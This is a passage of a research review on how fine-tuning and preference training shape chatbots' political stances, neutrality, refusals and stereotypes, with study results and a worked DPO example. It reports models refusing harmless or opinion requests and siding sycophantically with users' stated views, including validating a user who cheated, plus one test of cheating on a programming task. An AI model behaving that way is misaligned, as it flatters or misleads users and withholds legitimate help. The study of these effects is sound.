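These results mean that a left-leaning reward model is not good evidence of left-leaning raters, but they don't rule out an effect from raters. On the death penalty, the three models trained on ordinary preference data favoured the left-leaning statements, unlike the ones trained on facts. Röttger and colleagues found that chatbots' writing also leans against the death penalty, so on this topic the ordinary reward models match the chatbots better. Human preferences may explain this difference, but the two sets of reward models also have different base models.

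### Liberal and conservative raters

The best test would be to train copies of one model on feedback from people with different politics, and then compare what the copies write. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, 2025) did the first half of this. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers to prompts related to gender. They then used DPO to train one version of each of seven models on ratings from liberals, and another on the same number of ratings from conservatives.

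GPT-4o mini scored the versions trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness about 5 percentage points higher on that quality than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Conservatives had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, so they may have been easier to satisfy. Training on these ratings did not significantly change how toxic the models' answers were.

This shows that differences in how political groups rate answers can carry over into a finished model. It also suggests that the effect may be small and limited to the trait that people rated. Raters with the same politics also often disagreed with each other. On toxicity, agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

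But emotional awareness is different from political slant. A model could write warmly about both tenants and landlords, or about only one of them, and the study didn't test which. No experiment has turned up that both compares raters of different politics and measures political slant in writing. Researchers could extend the study fairly easily by asking the liberal-trained and conservative-trained versions for the same pair of rent-control leaflets.

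Preference training can change a model's politics if the data is partisan enough. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on preference data they had selected to favour right-leaning answers, and the model moved to the right on the Political Compass. This result supports the fourth condition for stated opinions, but we can infer little from it about ordinary raters, because the value gap in ordinary preference data appears to be small.

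Ordinary raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a study of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Training on such data would produce a chatbot that leans toward the views of whoever is asking, much like the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested. It might write equally enthusiastic leaflets for a tenant and a landlord, because each request reveals what the user wants.

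### When the rater is another model

Human raters may matter less now than they did for InstructGPT. Chalkidis reports that Meta said models generated most of its training data for Llama 3, and that OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain in recent documents how they use human comparisons, if they use them at all. In Anthropic's early method, Constitutional AI, a model applies a written list of principles. Anthropic presented this as a way to make values explicit instead of leaving them implicit in people's ratings.

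A model trained with an AI judge can't get a slant directly from human raters' politics, but it could get one from the judge. The judge may have picked up a political lean from its pretraining text, in which case what looks like an effect of the raters would come from skewed text. It may instead have picked up the lean from human raters who helped train it years earlier. The developer's written principles could also favour one side, or the judge could apply fair principles unevenly.

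Relying on one AI judge also removes a safeguard. Forty contractors may disagree about rent control, and some of their biases will cancel out. A single judge applies the same bias to every comparison, so more comparisons only make the reward model learn that bias more precisely. Using several judges helps only if their biases differ. Judges differ in at least one related task, since the framing scores in Phan and colleagues' benchmark depended on which model graded them.

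AI judges are easier to test than people because a developer can give them the same task thousands of times. For rent control, the developer could show the judge a strong and a weak leaflet in favour, then a strong and a weak leaflet against. A fair judge would score the strong leaflet higher by the same margin both times. If it rewarded strong writing only for the tenants' side, its scores would train the next model to write a strong leaflet for rent control and a weaker one against it, as in the original example.

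## At which training stage do neutral answers appear?

In the models that Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested in *Value Drifts*, neutral answers came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and preference optimisation on popular public datasets hardly changed them. A chatbot could learn to stay neutral about rent control by copying neutral example answers in SFT, or later, because raters preferred neutral answers. Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot can't show which happened. Bhatia and colleagues instead saved copies of several models throughout post-training and put the same questions to each copy.

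### Measuring stance during training

Bhatia and colleagues began with 8,100 prompts about values from PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings. Participants in 75 countries had written the prompts. GPT-4o reworded them as clear questions, and software grouped the questions by subject. The researchers kept 11 subjects on which people's values differ, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty and climate change, and randomly drew 50 questions on each, 550 in all.

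GPT-4o also graded the models' answers as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. An answer counted as neutral if it took neither side or avoided taking a position, so a refusal and an even-handed essay got the same label. The researchers averaged the probabilities of the three labels over the questions on each topic and tracked how the averages changed. The choice of grader mattered little, as Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the 25,000 answers it regraded.

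"Support" means support for the topic as the researchers worded it, not for the left or the right. An answer in favour of the death penalty and one in favour of climate action both count as support. The measure shows how often a model takes sides, but an average over all the topics is weak evidence of its politics.

### Neutral and supportive example answers

Bhatia and colleagues started from base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. They fine-tuned copies of each model on one of two public datasets. WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, supplied 255,751 training examples. Alpaca supplied 46,801 examples that an older OpenAI model had generated from 175 tasks written by people.

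The models trained on WildChat became mostly neutral early in training. The models trained on Alpaca took sides more often, usually in support of the topic. This matches the datasets, since 72.3% of WildChat's examples on the 11 topics were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions in general, so the stances were a side effect.

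In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals to answer and 38% were balanced answers. If that sample is typical, refusals made up about 45% of all the WildChat examples on these topics, and balanced answers about 27%. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the refusals reflect a tendency of GPT-3.5, which generated many of the ChatGPT answers in the dataset. A model trained to reproduce those answers also learns to decline the kinds of questions GPT-3.5 declined.

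The comparison is not a clean test of this idea, because WildChat is more than five times as large as Alpaca and its users asked about different things. A cleaner test would use the same questions and change only the model that answered them. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports such a test for other habits. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, collected answers from different models and trained copies of Gemini 3 Flash's base model on each set.

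One of the habits, doubting that the current year is 2026, persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not when they were the original answers in Olmo 3's data. So a model can pick up another model's quirks from that model's answers to ordinary prompts. This makes the GPT-3.5 explanation more plausible, although the experiment didn't test political neutrality.

The same experiment suggests that this kind of habit is hard to remove. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts with the ones from Olmo 3's data, the confusion about dates disappeared, but deleting the prompts changed almost nothing. If political refusals behave the same way, removing them from the data might not be enough, and a developer who wants fewer of them would need to supply better answers to political questions.

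Raters could still be indirectly responsible. If OpenAI's raters taught GPT-3.5 to avoid taking sides, other models may have learned the habit from its answers in WildChat, without ever learning from human ratings themselves. The habit would then have begun in GPT-3.5's training, even though neutral answers appeared at SFT in the Llama and Qwen experiments.

### Why ordinary preference data changed little

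Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on one of two public preference datasets, each with 60,908 pairs of answers. UltraFeedback contains scores for how helpful, honest and truthful answers are and how well they follow instructions. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, records which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. The researchers used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO.

None of the three methods changed the models' stances much on either dataset, though DPO changed them slightly more than the other two. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had become neutral on abortion after training on WildChat stayed neutral.

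The researchers' explanation is a small value gap. In most pairs, the preferred and the rejected answer took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or writing style. The formula for DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, shows why such pairs teach a model little about which side to take. For a question with a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, training tries to minimise this quantity, called the loss:

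loss = −log σ( *β* × [ log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)) ] )

Here π(*w*) is the probability the model assigns to the preferred answer, and π₀(*w*) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio π(*w*)/π₀(*w*) grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer. The number *β* controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

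#### A worked example

Suppose a model chooses a stance and a style independently. When asked about rent control, it is neutral 70% of the time, supportive 20% and opposed 10%. Half of its answers are short and half are detailed. The probability of a neutral, detailed answer is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Because the two probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, and each log ratio in the formula splits into a stance term and a style term:

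log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) = log(new probability of the stance/old probability) + log(new probability of the style/old probability)

A rater prefers a neutral, detailed answer to a neutral, short one. Both answers have the same stance term, log(π(neutral)/0.7), so it cancels when the formula subtracts one log ratio from the other. This leaves *β* × log(*d*/(1 − *d*)), where *d* is the probability of a detailed answer.

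With *β* at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693. If the model raises its share of detailed answers from 50% to 90%, the loss falls to 0.589. If it instead cuts its share of neutral answers from 70% to 10%, the loss stays at 0.693. The loss therefore rewards the change in style but neither rewards nor penalizes the change in stance. The result would be the same if both answers had supported rent control.

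Real models don't choose stance and style independently. Detailed answers may cover both sides more often than short ones, so a preference for detail could also make a model more neutral. The cancellation would then be only partial, which fits the small changes that Bhatia and colleagues measured.

### Preference data with opposing answers

To test whether the data or the training methods were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from the same two preference datasets and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one answer for a position and one against it. For the question "How do you think we should handle violent criminals?", one answer called the death penalty "a just and necessary measure" and the other argued for rehabilitation. The researchers labelled the supportive answers as preferred in some training runs and the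 opposing answers in others.

The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the preferred stance rose, averaged over the 11 topics. The figures are for models that had first been through SFT on WildChat.

| Method | Llama 3 3B, supportive answers preferred | Llama 3 3B, opposing answers preferred | Qwen 3 4B, supportive answers preferred | Qwen 3 4B, opposing answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
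| PPO | 0 | 5 | −2 | 1 |
| DPO | 42 | 49 | 44 | 23 |
| SimPO | 17 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

DPO can undo neutrality learned in SFT. The Llama model's share of neutral answers fell by about 40 points whether the preferred answers in the data were supportive or opposing. Neutral answers declined even though the pairs contrasted support with opposition, because a model that becomes much more likely to take one side must be less likely to stay neutral. The effect was strongest on abortion, where supportive answers rose by 84 points in one run and opposing answers rose by 90 in the other.

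Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance that a model already takes fairly often, but only partly teaches one that it rarely takes. The Qwen results fit this conclusion, since supportive answers rose by 44 points and opposing ones by 23. The Llama results don't fit it, because opposing answers rose slightly more than supportive ones. Opposing answers may have had more room to rise because they were rarer to begin with.

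SimPO trains the model without a frozen copy until the preferred answer is more likely than the rejected one by a set margin, after which there is little pressure to change further. It made the models moderately more supportive but almost never made them oppose anything. When opposing answers were preferred, the main change in the Llama model was that some of its supportive answers became neutral.

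The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. Another possible reason is that PPO trains the model on answers it generates itself, and a model that is nearly always neutral generates few partisan answers for the reward model to score highly.

#### How far the methods really differ

The ranking of the three methods is less certain than the main result. Bhatia and colleagues followed common recommendations for each method's settings, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of the other two. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model, so DPO's larger effect may come partly from larger adjustments.

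PPO also had a large effect on models trained with SFT on Alpaca. When training favored the opposing answers, PPO raised the probability of opposition by an average of 36 points, compared with 27 for DPO. This contradicts the general conclusion that PPO preserves the stances learned in SFT. But the evidence is unreliable, because the published changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca are identical on every topic, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

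*Value Drifts* also seems to reverse the effect of *β* in DPO. It states that a smaller *β* keeps a model closer to the frozen copy and a larger one permits bigger changes, but the formula implies the opposite. Suppose raters prefer a supportive answer to an equally well-written opposing one 90% of the time, odds of 9 to 1. If training fits those preferences perfectly, it multiplies the model's odds of supporting rather than opposing by 9^(1/*β*). That factor is 9 when *β* is 1, 81 when *β* is 0.5, and about 3.5 billion when *β* is 0.1, though real training stops long before that.

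A larger *β* therefore holds the model closer to where it started, as both Rafailov and colleagues and *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describe. Bhatia and colleagues report that a larger *β* reduces changes in stance for PPO, but write that their DPO experiments confirmed the opposite. That result could come from a labelling mistake or from stopping before training had settled. In Shapira and colleagues' calculation about raters, *β* is roughly the inverse quantity, so a larger *β* means more change.

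### Larger models and other traits

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a similar pattern in much larger commercial models. The researchers applied SFT, but none of the later training, to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released versions. The two groups scored similarly on a range of tests, including how often they refused harmless requests that looked harmful, complied with harmful ones, and cheated on a programming task.

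None of the tests measured political neutrality. Of the behaviours they did measure, refusing harmless requests is the closest to avoiding a political question. The researchers warn against applying the result to other companies' models. One reader of the Google DeepMind post asked how the models had scored before SFT, since without those figures the similarity could be due as much to pretraining as to SFT. Another suggested that Google's later safety training may be ineffective, in which case the result would be weak evidence about what such training can do.

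#### Values in Olmo 3

In Olmo 3, preference optimisation had a larger effect. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* used 43,960 requests, each of which brought two values into conflict, to test the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model at each stage of its training. Another model judged how strongly each answer favoured either value, and the researchers used these judgements to rank 265 values at each stage. The ranking changed substantially during supervised fine-tuning and again during direct preference optimisation, but little during the final reinforcement learning, which used only tasks with checkable answers.

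SFT made Olmo 3 more cautious, and DPO then made it less cautious. According to MATS, the research programme that supported the work, most of the change during DPO came from a weaker tendency to refuse. If many of a model's neutral political answers are refusals, as in WildChat, this kind of preference training would make the model less neutral.

Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted the changes from the preference data before any training (*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*). They measured how the model's internal activity differed between the preferred and rejected answers, and compared those differences with the activity linked to each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74, which supports the idea that differences between the paired answers determine what preference training teaches.

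A further experiment shows that other things matter besides the value gap. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons, where the preferred answer is the safer one, the model became less safe. Their explanation is that even the preferred answers were much less safe than what Olmo 3 would have written. A similar problem could arise with neutrality. If the preferred answer in a pair leans slightly toward rent control and the rejected one leans heavily toward it, training on the pair could still pull a fully neutral model toward rent control, even though the pair rewards moderation.

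#### Preferences about the assistant's behaviour

The content of the preference pairs also seems to explain a difference between two versions of Olmo. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested whether the 32-billion-parameter models favoured harmless options over harmful ones. In the Instruct version, this tendency stayed flat through SFT and jumped during DPO. In the Think version, which went through the same stages, it barely changed. Only the Instruct version's pairs contained information about the assistant's conduct, because they compared chat answers, while the Think version's compared strong and weak reasoning.

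Results on agreement with the user are more mixed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) asked models for their opinions after the user had stated one. Olmo 3 7B sided with the user in 79.6% of its answers after SFT and 81.8% after DPO, where 50% would be neutral. For Tülu 3 8B, another open model, the figure rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the effect of a stated view on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more than doubled during DPO, from 19 to 42 percentage points. So even a model that learned in SFT to answer plain questions neutrally may later become less neutral when users state their views.

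A leaning may change even less after SFT if the model isn't asked about it directly. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured how often a small Olmo 2 model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence without the stereotype. The figure was 59.1% after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and about 59.4% after reinforcement learning, so these stages didn't remove the bias. However, the test covers social groups rather than politics, and the model doesn't write anything in it.

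#### Training a model to prefer neutrality

Preference optimisation can teach neutrality if the training data favours neutral answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, 2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-8B on pairs in which the neutral answer was always preferred. They tested it on personal requests rather than politics. When users said they intended to do something harmful, training reduced the share of answers that explicitly endorsed or criticised the plan from 15.7% to 0.6%. On general requests for advice, the share fell from 11.5% to 7.8%.

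The trained model was neutral only in that it gave no verdict. When a user wrote that he didn't really love his girlfriend and had cheated on her, the model replied, "Your feelings are valid", and offered sympathy without discussing what he had done. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that it accepted users' framing and validated their emotions more often than the model trained with the researchers' own method, which rewards answers acceptable to everyone affected. A political answer could likewise give no opinion on rent control yet describe the issue entirely from the tenants' point of view.

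### Which stage explains a chatbot's neutrality

*Value Drifts* weakens the case that raters taught chatbots to be neutral. A model can learn neutrality from example answers alone, and training on ordinary preference data then does little to change this. A chatbot's neutral answers are therefore not evidence that its raters preferred neutrality. They also don't show that the example answers were free of slant. The fine-tuning data that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned left, so a model could learn during fine-tuning both to avoid giving opinions and to favour one side in other text.

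The result may not hold for companies that design their own preference data, as Anthropic did when it rewarded Claude for being reluctant to offer opinions. Such data can pair an answer that gives an opinion with one that politely declines, a kind of contrast that UltraFeedback mostly lacks. Preference training is therefore a plausible source of Claude's neutral answers, though outsiders can't test this.

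The order of the stages also matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes that each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so a single sequence can't separate a stage's effect from what the model inherited. Bhatia and colleagues always applied SFT first, so their results show only that common preference data had little effect on models whose stances SFT had already shaped. The same data might have a larger effect on a base model, whose answers vary more.

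They also studied only small open models and public datasets. They asked only direct questions about values, so all of their evidence about neutrality concerns the leanings that models state. A model trained on WildChat could answer all 550 questions neutrally and still write a better leaflet for rent control than against it, and the questions would not reveal this.

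## Does training on opinion questions carry over to other tasks?

A developer who wants a chatbot to stay neutral can train it on questions such as "What do you think of rent control?", paired with neutral answers. This training may also affect requests it didn't include. It may *carry over across topics*, so that training on a question about gun control changes how the model answers a question about rent control. It may also *carry over across tasks*, so that training on the question about rent control changes the leaflets the model writes about rent control. The training's narrow coverage can explain slanted leaflets only if carry-over across tasks is weak, whether carry-over across topics is strong or weak.

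Experiments show that opinions carry over from one topic to another. Fewer experiments compare tasks, and their results are mixed. Most of them concern gender or race rather than politics.

### Eleven mixtures of survey answers

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reports the most detailed experiment on topics. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

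They used half of each set for training, with 25 rewordings of every question, and held back the other half. For each pair of groups, they made 11 mixtures of training data. In the party data, the share of examples with the Democrats' answer ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and the rest had the Republicans' answer.

The researchers trained base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along five paths:

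- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model gives several answers to the same question, eight in this case, and learns from the differences in their rewards. For each question, the researchers picked one of the two groups at random, with odds set by the mixture, and rewarded the answers that matched that group's. In the main experiment, they used an even split until the last stage of each path and varied the mixture only in that stage.

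#### Agreement and amplification

A model's *agreement score* is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the number of its answers that match the first group's and *b* is the number that match the second group's. A score of 0.5 means its answers match each group's equally often. The *amplification score* compares the agreement score to *p*, the first group's share of the training data. It is the agreement score minus *p* when *p* is above 0.5, and *p* minus the agreement score when *p* is below 0.5. A positive amplification score means the model is more one-sided than its data.

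For example, after SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72 on the party questions used in training, which it would get by matching the Democrats on 72 of the 100 questions and the Republicans on 28. The amplification score is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40% Democratic answers, agreement was 0.26 and amplification was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14. A 20-point difference in the training data thus produced a 46-point difference in the answers.

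Some of this amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model learned the 60% mixture perfectly and gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question. Its most probable answer would always be the Democratic one, so its agreement score would be 1. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on every path, most of all for SFT, but remained positive on average.

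Amplification was 13 to 17 points after SFT alone, but 0 to 8 points after SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO. It was also much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. Adding five times as many general-knowledge questions to the SFT data did not remove it, so a small set of opinion examples can affect a model even when most of its training data is about something else.

### Questions that the training left out

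The held-back questions test carry-over across topics. The table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models and five paths.

| Groups compared | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | +11.7 | −3.3 |
| College graduates and people with at most high school | +10.4 | −15.2 |
| Evangelical Protestants and everyone else | +12.7 | −4.5 |

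Negative scores can still reflect some carryover, because a model whose agreement score didn't change with the mixture would average −25. The averages cover the eight mixtures from 10% to 90%, leaving out the even split. If agreement stayed at 0.5, the model would be 10, 20, 30 and 40 points less one-sided than its data on either side of the even split. Any other fixed agreement score would give the same average, because a constant lean raises amplification on one side of the split as much as it lowers it on the other.

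A score of 0 would mean the answers followed the mixture on average. By this standard, about 87% of the mixture's effect carried over to new questions for party, 82% for religion and 39% for education. Most of the change in the answers occurred between mixtures of 30% and 70%, and more extreme mixtures added little.

The difference between party and education is plausible, because a party's positions on different issues go together. A model that learns to answer like a Democrat on guns can use associations from pretraining to predict what Democrats think about taxes. A graduate's opinion on one issue is less useful for predicting their opinion on another.

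But the models had apparently learned, at least in part, which option number to give rather than which political position to take. When the researchers reversed the order of the options on the trained questions, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so more Democratic training data made the answers less Democratic. Some of the carry-over to new questions could therefore come from a tendency to choose high or low numbers. On 67% of the trained religion questions, for instance, the evangelicals' answer had the higher number. This tendency couldn't affect a leaflet, which has no numbered options.

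Even without this problem, results on the held-back questions would be weak evidence about leaflets, because the questions cover new subjects but are still multiple-choice survey questions. The researchers also ran three tests of social bias, and training on opinions had no consistent effect on the scores. Two scores barely changed with the mix of groups in the training data. The third, which measures whether a person's age, gender or race affects yes-or-no decisions about them, changed when nearly all the data came from one group, but not in a consistent direction. These tests differ from the training in both topic and task, so they can't show which difference prevented carry-over.

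#### Learning to have opinions at all

The survey experiment gave models no way to abstain, so it doesn't show whether neutrality carries over across topics. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) offers limited, indirect evidence by testing whether training on a non-political preference changes political answers. The researchers trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer southern ones, expecting each to adopt the politics of its region. Both models changed their answers to many political questions, but neither moved clearly to the left or right.

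The researchers suggest that the models had mainly learned to express opinions. The original model denied having personal beliefs, but every training example expressed a definite belief. If so, declining to give an opinion is a general habit that training on an unrelated subject can weaken. Training on a few political topics could plausibly strengthen the habit on others. But the trained models also contradicted themselves and gave incoherent reasons, so some of the changes may have occurred because training damaged the models. The political test again consisted of direct questions.

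### Can further training remove a learned preference?

The survey experiment also tested whether a second round of training could undo the first. It started with 11 versions of Llama, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT brought every version back to 0.5 when 40% to 60% of the new data was Democratic. The second round therefore largely overwrote what the models had learned before.

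DPO preserved much more of the original preference. Balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided ones needed data with a clear majority of opposite answers to return to 0.5. Some versions trained with both DPO and GRPO never returned to 0.5 with any mixture. When GRPO came last, this happened to 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions.

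GRPO has difficulty with one-sided models. If a model gives the Republican answer all eight times, the eight rewards are the same and the model has nothing to learn from. The comparison of SFT with DPO has the same weakness as Bhatia and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PPO, because the researchers used a learning rate 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO.

Models with the same agreement score can also differ in how easily an instruction reverses their answers. The researchers told models to disregard the question and give the other group's option number. Among models with a final score near 0.5, this instruction reversed 58% of the relevant answers in those that had also been balanced after the first stage of training. It reversed only 7% in those that had been strongly Republican after that stage and 5% in those that had been strongly Democratic. Each group had only two to four models,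 but the large differences suggest that a balanced score can hide a model's training history.

"Balanced" here means a model gives Democratic answers to half the questions and Republican answers to the rest. A chatbot that declines to discuss rent control is neutral in a different sense, and these results don't show how easily training could add or remove that kind of neutrality.

### Carry-over from tasks to opinions

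One part of the survey experiment tested carry-over in the opposite direction, from ordinary tasks to opinions. The researchers used the trained Llama models as teachers for three smaller models. Each student learned to reproduce a teacher's answers to 5,000 questions about common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, none of which asked for an opinion.

The students still picked up some of their teachers' preferences. On the survey questions used to train the teachers, the average gap in agreement was 62.8 points between teachers trained toward opposite groups and 1.5 to 5.6 points between their students, depending on the student model. The students' gaps were small, but they were in the same direction for every training path, pair of groups and type of task. A habit of choosing certain option numbers can't explain all of these gaps, because the mathematics answers were free text.

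*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also found that training on other tasks can change the opinions a model states. Fine-tuning models on classification, conversation, question-answering and summarisation significantly changed their scores on the test.

These results suggest that a model's opinions are not fully separate from its other tasks. Developers also have reason to check example answers that come from another chatbot, even when the answers have nothing to do with politics. But carry-over may not be equally strong in both directions. If a student model becomes slightly more Democratic after copying arithmetic answers, that is weak evidence about whether a model that has learned to decline opinion questions will write fairer leaflets.

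### From multiple-choice answers to written text

The closest political experiment is a side test by Weeber, Ceron and Padó in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025). They used DPO to make two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 3.5 3B, agree with left-wing or right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos. Each training set had 20,000 examples, and in every example the model only had to agree or disagree.

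Training on short answers also changed the slant of longer texts. The researchers then asked the models for opinionated summaries on subjects such as privatisation and public ownership, and had another model judge which side each summary took. On nearly all the issues, the models trained on left-wing answers wrote the most left-leaning summaries, the models trained on right-wing answers wrote the least left-leaning ones, and the original models fell in between.

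The effect on writing was limited, however. Almost all the models still leaned left in their summaries, including those trained to give right-wing answers. An opinionated summary is close to a stated opinion, because the request invites the model to take a side. A leaflet whose side the user has already chosen would be a harder test. Weeber and colleagues trained the models to take sides, and training them to stay neutral may carry over differently. A model can use the right-wing positions it has learned when it writes an essay, but learning to decline to take sides doesn't teach it what to write in a leaflet.

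#### A test with neutral answers

Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, trained models to give neutral answers, though the questions were about gender and the models took speech as input. In one type of question, a recorded voice says "I am going to be late", and the accompanying text describes a phone call between a nurse and a doctor "because he was late". The model has to say who was late. The researchers trained some versions to choose the stereotypical answer, some the opposite and some "Can't be determined".

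After training, the models answered nearly perfectly on new examples of the same test, but the training carried over only partly to a second multiple-choice test. LLaMA-Omni, which had learned to be neutral on the first test, answered "None of the above" more than 70% of the time on the second, although this wasn't one of the options. It seems to have learned to reject the available answers rather than to treat men and women alike.

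The researchers also gave the models longer tasks, in which they had to advise a distressed worker, suggest a career, decide on a promotion or write a bedtime story. They compared the original models with versions trained to choose the anti-stereotypical answer. The effect of the training varied from task to task. Some scores, such as how strongly a model recommended women for leadership, moved slightly in the intended direction, while others, including how much emotional support a model offered, moved the wrong way.

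This is the best evidence that correcting multiple-choice answers may do little for longer text. But the long-form test had only 80 prompts, all with synthetic voices, and the comparison of longer answers left out the version trained to be neutral. A text chatbot trained on thousands of written answers might carry over what it learned to other tasks better than a speech model trained to give short labels.

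### Stereotypes in direct and indirect tests

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence about differences between tasks by testing models for social bias both indirectly and directly. The indirect test adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology. A model sees a list of names typical of two groups, such as Black and White Americans, and fills the blanks in a sentence like "___ is good as ___ is bad". In the direct test that follows, the model rates its agreement with the stereotyped sentence, which now names the groups, on a five-point scale.

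The indirect score is the share of runs in which both choices fit the stereotype, and the direct score is the share in which the model agrees or strongly agrees. For stereotypes about men in science and women in the arts, GPT-4o scored 0.79 on the indirect test and 0.01 on the direct one. For age stereotypes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.86 and 0.00. The indirect score was higher for all six models on all six stereotypes.

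To see what training contributes, Zhao and colleagues applied DPO to two small Llama 3.2 base models, using Anthropic's comparisons of harmful and harmless answers. They tested the models every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell during training and almost disappeared in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed within roughly the same range. This resembles narrow coverage, since training reduced bias in what the models said about groups when asked, but not in the associations they used in another task.

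However, the two scores aren't directly comparable. The direct test counts "neutral" as unbiased, while the indirect test has no neutral option. A model that chose one name from each group and assigned them to "good" and "bad" at random would score 0.5 on the indirect test. On race, all six models scored below that, between 0.27 and 0.46, which is higher than their direct scores but weak evidence of a strong racial stereotype. The test's format is a less likely explanation for the higher scores on gender, age and disability.

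Results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, show that a low explicit bias score can have causes other than post-training. Zhao and colleagues report an explicit bias of only 0.03 for the base version, before any post-training. The post-trained version averages 0.21 across the six stereotypes. This doesn't show that post-training made the model more biased, because base models often handle rating scales badly.

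#### Seven tasks and nine kinds of bias

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same stereotypes appear when the task changes, using newer models and a wider range of tasks. They cite Bai and colleagues (2024), who found widespread implicit bias in models that passed tests for explicit bias. The 2026 study covers seven models, seven tasks and nine kinds of bias, including caste, race, religion and party politics.

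The two explicit tasks are choosing which of two people should receive authority or resources and judging which of two sentences is more plausible. The four implicit tasks are completing a sentence, filling in a blank, continuing a story and assigning people to roles. Kumar and colleagues treat essay-writing as an intermediate case. Each score is the share of answered requests that got a stereotypical answer. The table gives the average scores for the explicit and implicit tasks, then the separate scores for two of the implicit tasks.

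| Model | Explicit tasks | Implicit tasks | Filling in a blank | Continuing a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.989 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.848 | 0.471 | 0.996 | 0.245 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.731 | 0.604 | 0.996 | 0.146 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 0.908 | 0.785 | 0.994 | 0.259 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 0.886 | 0.818 | 0.994 | 0.327 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.783 | 0.831 | 0.994 | 0.384 |
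| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.643 | 0.717 | 0.992 | 0.255 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models resist stereotypes in explicit tasks and reproduce them in implicit ones. Their averages don't support this as a general rule, because four of the seven models gave more stereotypical answers in the explicit tasks. Their main example, GPT-5.4-mini, refused more of the decisions than the sentence completions, but it chose the stereotypical option in 100% of the decisions it answered and in only 57% of its sentence completions.

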